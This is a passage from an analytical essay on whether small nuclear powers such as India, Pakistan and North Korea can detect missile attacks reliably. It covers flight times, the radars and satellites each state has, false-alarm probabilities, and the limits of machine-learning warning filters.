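where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores the air, the Earth's curvature and the time the motors burn, so it is only a guide. At 600 km it gives just under six minutes. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated flight times between India and Pakistan as short as 300 seconds. The shortest come from firing a long-range missile at a nearby target, since it has speed to spare and can take a flatter path.

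Other estimates are lower. CISS, a Pakistani research institute, puts the flight time at under three minutes, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives two to five minutes for a supersonic missile. By the formula, a three-minute flight covers about 160 km. That fits cities near the border, such as Lahore, but not Karachi or Mumbai.

A missile fired from western China, 2,000 km away, would reach Delhi in about 11 minutes. One fired from South Korea, 200 km away, could reach Pyongyang in less than four, but South Korea has no nuclear weapons. A missile from an American submarine 2,000 km away would take about 11 minutes to reach North Korea, and one from an American silo would take about half an hour.

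Detection takes part of this time. In *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) considered a missile fired at New Delhi from Sargodha, a Pakistani air base. They assumed India had placed a Green Pine, its Israeli-made missile detection radar, at Ambala, north of Delhi. Ambala is about 430 km from Sargodha, so the Earth's curvature would hide the missile until it had climbed to about 11 km. The radar would detect it about a minute and a half after launch. An infrared satellite would do no better, because clouds can hide a missile for about the first minute.

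That leaves about three minutes to check the signal, inform the leaders and act, or at most nine for the most distant targets. Mian and colleagues concluded that there would be no time to consult anyone, so any response would have to be planned in advance. In two past false alarms, American officers reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data and lost their posts as a result, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. A missile fired from Sargodha would reach Delhi in less time than that.

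### What sensors each state has

Pakistan has many radars, but it bought most of them to detect aircraft. In 1976 its air force ordered six long-range radars and 45 mobile short-range ones, according to Quwa (2022), a news site that covers Pakistan's armed forces. It has since added radars that are harder to jam. Quwa mentions a powerful radar comparable to Green Pine only as something Pakistan could develop. In May 2026 Quwa listed nine domestic radar programmes and a passive sensor, which locates objects by the radio signals they emit and so would miss a ballistic missile that emits none.

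China has supplied Pakistan with ZDK-03 radar aircraft, according to *A Preliminary Study on China's Military Assistance to Pakistan*, a Taiwanese navy paper by 莊 and 劉. In the four-day war with India in May 2025, Pakistan combined ground radar, airborne radar and data links into one network, Asia Times reports. After the war, Pakistan's government announced that China had offered it a newer radar aircraft, the KJ-500, according to Kadidal's *Pakistan announces Chinese J-35 aircraft offer*. China also offered the HQ-19, a system designed to shoot down ballistic missiles, so its radar might help with warning. In May 2026, Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* still described both as offers.

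A ballistic missile with a range of 600 km reaches about 2.4 km a second, roughly ten times the speed of an airliner, and comes down steeply. An air-defence network may therefore detect it late or not at all. Quwa similarly argues that the advertised 260 km range of Pakistan's HQ-9BE air-defence missiles is for aircraft, and is not evidence that they could protect the country from ballistic missiles.

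India is better equipped. Besides Green Pine, it has developed a related radar, Swordfish, for its missile defence programme. It also has Russian S-400 air-defence systems, which played a critical role against missiles and drones in the May 2025 war, according to a newspaper article reprinted in *Newspaper Clippings* (2026), a publication of India's defence research agency, DRDO. Anirudh Sharma, the head of the Indian start-up Digantara, told *The Week* (2026) that the interceptions in that war relied on radar and came late in the missiles' flight. Digantara is developing infrared satellites to detect launches, so Sharma has a product to promote. There is no public sign that India already has such satellites.

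India has also considered buying a Voronezh, a large Russian warning radar, for more than $4 billion. *India May Acquire Advanced Russian Radar System* (Mishra, 2024) described the talks as advanced, but no contract seems to have followed. The radar has a range of 6,000 km, enough to reach beyond Beijing according to Shephard Media's *US sanctions fail to rattle India*. That range would help more against China than against Pakistan. According to The Space Review, India has good sites for radars that could cover most possible Pakistani launch sites, but it would need satellites to cover them all.

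Outsiders can mostly only guess at what sensors North Korea has. It has many old air-defence radars of Soviet design, and in March 2025 its state media showed a radar aircraft converted from a transport plane. The reconnaissance satellite it launched in November 2023 takes pictures and cannot watch continuously for missile launches. It isn't publicly known whether North Korea has a radar that can track ballistic missiles, or whether Russia or China would pass on a warning.

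*Early warning*, a page on a website about Russian nuclear forces, lists 15 operational Russian warning radars at 11 sites, one of them in Belarus, as of 2026. That count includes the two at Armavir in southern Russia, which Ukrainian drones attacked on 23 May 2024. The attack seems to have damaged both, and there is no public confirmation that they work again. The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days later, but it is unclear whether it was damaged.

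The state of Russia's satellites is also uncertain. Russia has launched six of a new type since 2015, and four may still work, according to *Early warning*. Four could provide continuous coverage of all potential launch areas, but reliable detection would probably take the planned ten. In December 2025, NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reported Podvig's conclusion that only one still worked, since the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections. His conclusion was probably premature. Other trackers noticed that four satellites had begun to drift west together around September 2025, which looks like a planned manoeuvre. They also noticed radio activity consistent with normal operation.

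| State | Infrared warning satellites | Radars for tracking ballistic missiles | Estimated shortest flight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | None known | None known, though air-defence radars might detect some | 3–5 minutes from India |
| India | None known, one company developing them | Green Pine and Swordfish | 3–5 minutes from Pakistan, about 11 from China |
| North Korea | None known | Unknown | Under 4 minutes from South Korea (conventional), about 11 from a submarine |
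| Russia | Possibly four of a planned ten | 15 radars, two of them possibly out of service | About 30 minutes from American silos, less from submarines |

### Relying on radar alone

India and Pakistan would have to judge an alarm mostly by radar. In the calm-year example, satellite confirmation could raise the credibility of a radar alarm from 1.2% to as much as 92%. A second radar would add less, because the same flock of birds or unusual weather could mislead both. Mian and colleagues mention birds and unusual weather, as well as reports that the Patriot system generated many false radar signals in Iraq in 2003.

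They saw little value in satellites for South Asia because satellites would not give earlier warning than radar. They were right about the timing but overlooked that satellites could confirm a radar warning. A heat signal that arrived together with the radar track would rule out birds without adding any delay.

India and Pakistan fired conventional missiles at each other in May 2025, and some of their missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In another war, the most common false alarm of a nuclear attack might be a conventionally armed missile, and every working sensor would confirm that the missile was real. If one incoming missile in 1,000 carried a nuclear warhead, software that never mistook anything else for a missile would still be right in only one of every 1,000 nuclear alarms.

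The launch site is not a reliable guide either. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* points out that Pakistan's sea-based Babur missiles make it harder to tell where a launch came from, and that its Ababeel missile, which can carry several warheads, adds a further complication. Software that had learned which sites house nuclear missiles would be little help in assessing a launch from the sea.

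### Few events and few launches to learn from

False alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, as the Union of Concerned Scientists warned when China was considering building one. The Soviet Union accepted its first warning satellites for service in December 1982 (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). The false alarm that Petrov dismissed came nine months later. The Greenland radar that mistook the moon for an attack in 1960 was also new. Engineers usually fix such errors only after they happen, so most of a new system's errors have yet to occur.

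Crews and procedures are new as well. On 13 January 1978, during a visit by a senior party official, the commander of a Soviet warning radar in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. A missile fired between India and Pakistan might take less than seven minutes to reach its target.

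There is also little evidence of how reliable a new network is. Suppose it has recorded 20 ambiguous events a year for two years and has never raised a false alarm. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate could be as high as 7.5%. If the prior probability of an attack in a crisis is 10% and the system detects 99% of attacks, an alarm might be only about 60% likely to be true. The same calculation with 999 events, the number of possible-threat conferences in the American record, gives 97%.

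Russia has this problem too, despite its decades of experience. Its older satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that a missile would appear against dark space, but Hendrickx explains in *EKS* that the setting sun could blind them. The new satellites apparently look down, so they have to pick out a missile against sunlit cloud and fires. Recordings from the old satellites would be poor training data for the new ones.

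Small powers can also observe relatively few launches. Dawn's *Pakistan successfully conducts training launch of Fateh-II missile system* mentions Pakistani tests of a missile with a range of 120 km, a ballistic missile with a range of 450 km and a cruise missile with a range of 750 km. India's radars may not have detected all of them, since a cruise missile can fly below the radar horizon. If India could observe 20 Pakistani launches a year, its software would have to detect every one for 15 years to show that it detects at least 99% of them.

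India and Pakistan must have collected more data during the 2025 war, but probably little on the missiles they would use for a nuclear attack. Their engineers would therefore have to simulate ordinary launches as well as attacks, whereas large powers mainly need to simulate attacks. They would also have fewer real recordings for correcting the simulator. Machine learning has its strongest case in launch detection, but a small power may be unable to test even that on real data.

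### Losing one of a few sensors

A state with few sensors can lose much of its warning in a single strike, as Armavir shows. The drones that reached Armavir were conventional weapons used in a conventional war. India also said in May 2025 that it had struck air-defence radars in Pakistan.

The sudden loss of a radar is a fairly strong sign of attack in peacetime, but a much weaker one during a conventional war. Suppose an attacker would knock out a given radar 90% of the time at the start of a nuclear attack, and the radar otherwise has a 1% chance of failing unexpectedly in peacetime. If the prior probability of a nuclear attack is 1%, losing the radar raises it to about 48%. In a conventional war, the same radar might have a 30% chance of being out of action for other reasons, and losing it would raise the probability from 1% to only about 3%.

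Software fitted to peacetime data would use the first calculation when it should use the second. Engineers could correct the software if they knew how often conventional strikes destroy radars, but they could hardly learn that before the war began.

A single radar is also easier to deceive, because a false echo is enough if no satellite is monitoring for the heat of a missile's exhaust.

### Can software, bought data or a partner fill the gap?

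Machine learning can only sort signals that a sensor has already recorded, so it cannot replace a missing sensor or find a missile that is still below the radar's horizon. But it could make better use of the sensors a state already has, because a crude threshold is not hard to improve on. Suppose a simple rule that sounds an alarm above a certain speed and height flags 1 harmless event in 100, and a trained model flags 1 in 1,000. If both detect 99% of attacks and the prior probability that an event is an attack is 1%, an alarm from the rule has a 50% chance of being real, and an alarm from the model has a 91% chance.

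A state would struggle to prove that its model had such a low error rate, but it could show that the model was better than the rule. Engineers could run 200 recorded harmless tracks through both. If the rule flagged 20 and the model flagged 2, the model would almost certainly be better on tracks of that kind, even though its true error rate could be as high as 3%. They would also need to check that the model detected the same real launches as the rule, since a model that never flagged anything would raise no false alarms.

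However, a rule may hold up better than a trained model in new conditions, as the simple ratio of P to S waves did in the seismic tests. War would be a new condition for any model trained in peacetime. Running both programs and showing operators both results would be a sensible precaution.

Engineers could also train a model on another country's recordings and then adjust it with local ones, as researchers did when they adapted seismic software from California for use in Kentucky. A small nuclear power would still need some labelled local recordings, and its sensors would have to resemble the other country's.

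Buying satellite data would give a weaker nuclear power evidence from a second physical effect, which software cannot provide. Sharma claims that infrared sensors in space can detect a launch within seconds and that better detection makes restraint more likely. The first claim may be true under a clear sky, but clouds can delay detection by about a minute. The second depends on whether leaders use the extra time to think. Ordinary commercial imaging satellites would not be enough, because a satellite in low orbit stays in view of a region for only about ten minutes at a time. A buyer would need continuous coverage and a link that delivers data within seconds.

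The buyer would also need the raw images, or at least each track, because it could not examine the software that produced the alerts. It could test the service on its own announced missile tests and on its neighbours'. If the service reported all of 100 known launches, it probably misses less than 3% in peacetime. These tests wouldn't show whether the buyer would keep receiving data during a war, especially if the company's government objected or the enemy jammed the link.

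A partner's warning feed has much the same strengths and weaknesses. The United States has shared satellite warning data to varying degrees with NATO, Israel, Japan and South Korea, according to The Space Review. During the 1991 Gulf War it passed warnings of Scud launches to Israel, where people used them to take shelter. Shared warnings suit this purpose because taking shelter after a false alarm does little harm. Relying on the same feed to launch missiles would require much more trust. The partner might withhold a warning to prevent escalation or send a false one for its own reasons, and no number of accurate reports in peacetime could rule that out.

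A partner feed could still be the best available check on a single radar. If the feed reported nothing while the radar showed a missile, officers would have a reason to doubt the radar. But they could give the missing report much weight only if they already knew how often the feed missed launches and how many seconds it took to arrive. Between India and Pakistan, a one-minute delay would use up a third of the time left after the radar detected a missile.

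### Retaliating only after a detonation

A state that waits for a nuclear explosion before retaliating does not need software to recognise an attack in flight. The Soviet Union chose a version of this approach. According to Podvig, it considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because its radars could not detect missiles early enough to leave time for a decision. Its later satellites did not significantly change that.

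In peacetime, the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leadership believed a warning, it could issue a "preliminary command" that connected the system but did not order a launch. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership could order a launch. A false alarm could therefore have led at most to the preliminary command. Leaders could also choose not to respond, and Podvig thinks they might not have retaliated against a single detonation.

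It is unclear whether Russia still works this way. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a response to "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against it, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as a sign that launch on warning is possible but not necessarily preferred, since the geography has not changed. Russia would also have less evidence for judging whether such data is reliable, because its satellite and radar coverage has gaps.

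A state that waits has to detect the explosion instead. Compression waves would cross 600 km of rock in about a minute and a half, and engineers could use recordings of real nuclear tests to check software that recognises them. Most of those tests were underground, though, and a wartime weapon might explode in the air. Light sensors could help detect an explosion in the air, but the state would need several, since only one satellite recorded the disputed Vela flash.

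The state's weapons and someone with authority to use them have to survive the first explosions. One Soviet document cited by Podvig assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. At that rate, a country with 50 launchers would have seven or eight left. Whether that is enough to deter an attack is a question of strategy, but more hiding places would strengthen deterrence, unlike better warning software.

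In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists described India, Pakistan and North Korea as storing their warheads separately from their missiles, which makes launch on warning impossible. That may no longer be true of all their weapons. India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, and SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reported in 2021 that Indian and Chinese experts tended to believe their countries shared this stance. Pakistan has made no such promise, and *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) notes that it does not regularly publish official documents on its nuclear posture. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. To launch that strike before any explosion, North Korea would need an attack detector, which it is not known to have.

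Such a state can still use an early alarm to move its leaders to shelter or send missile launchers out of their garrisons. A trained filter that cut false alarms would prevent some unnecessary moves and wear on equipment, and its mistakes would rarely be disastrous. Dispersing launchers in a crisis carries a risk, however, because the other side's satellites may photograph them leaving, and its analysts would have to decide whether the move was a precaution or preparation for an attack.
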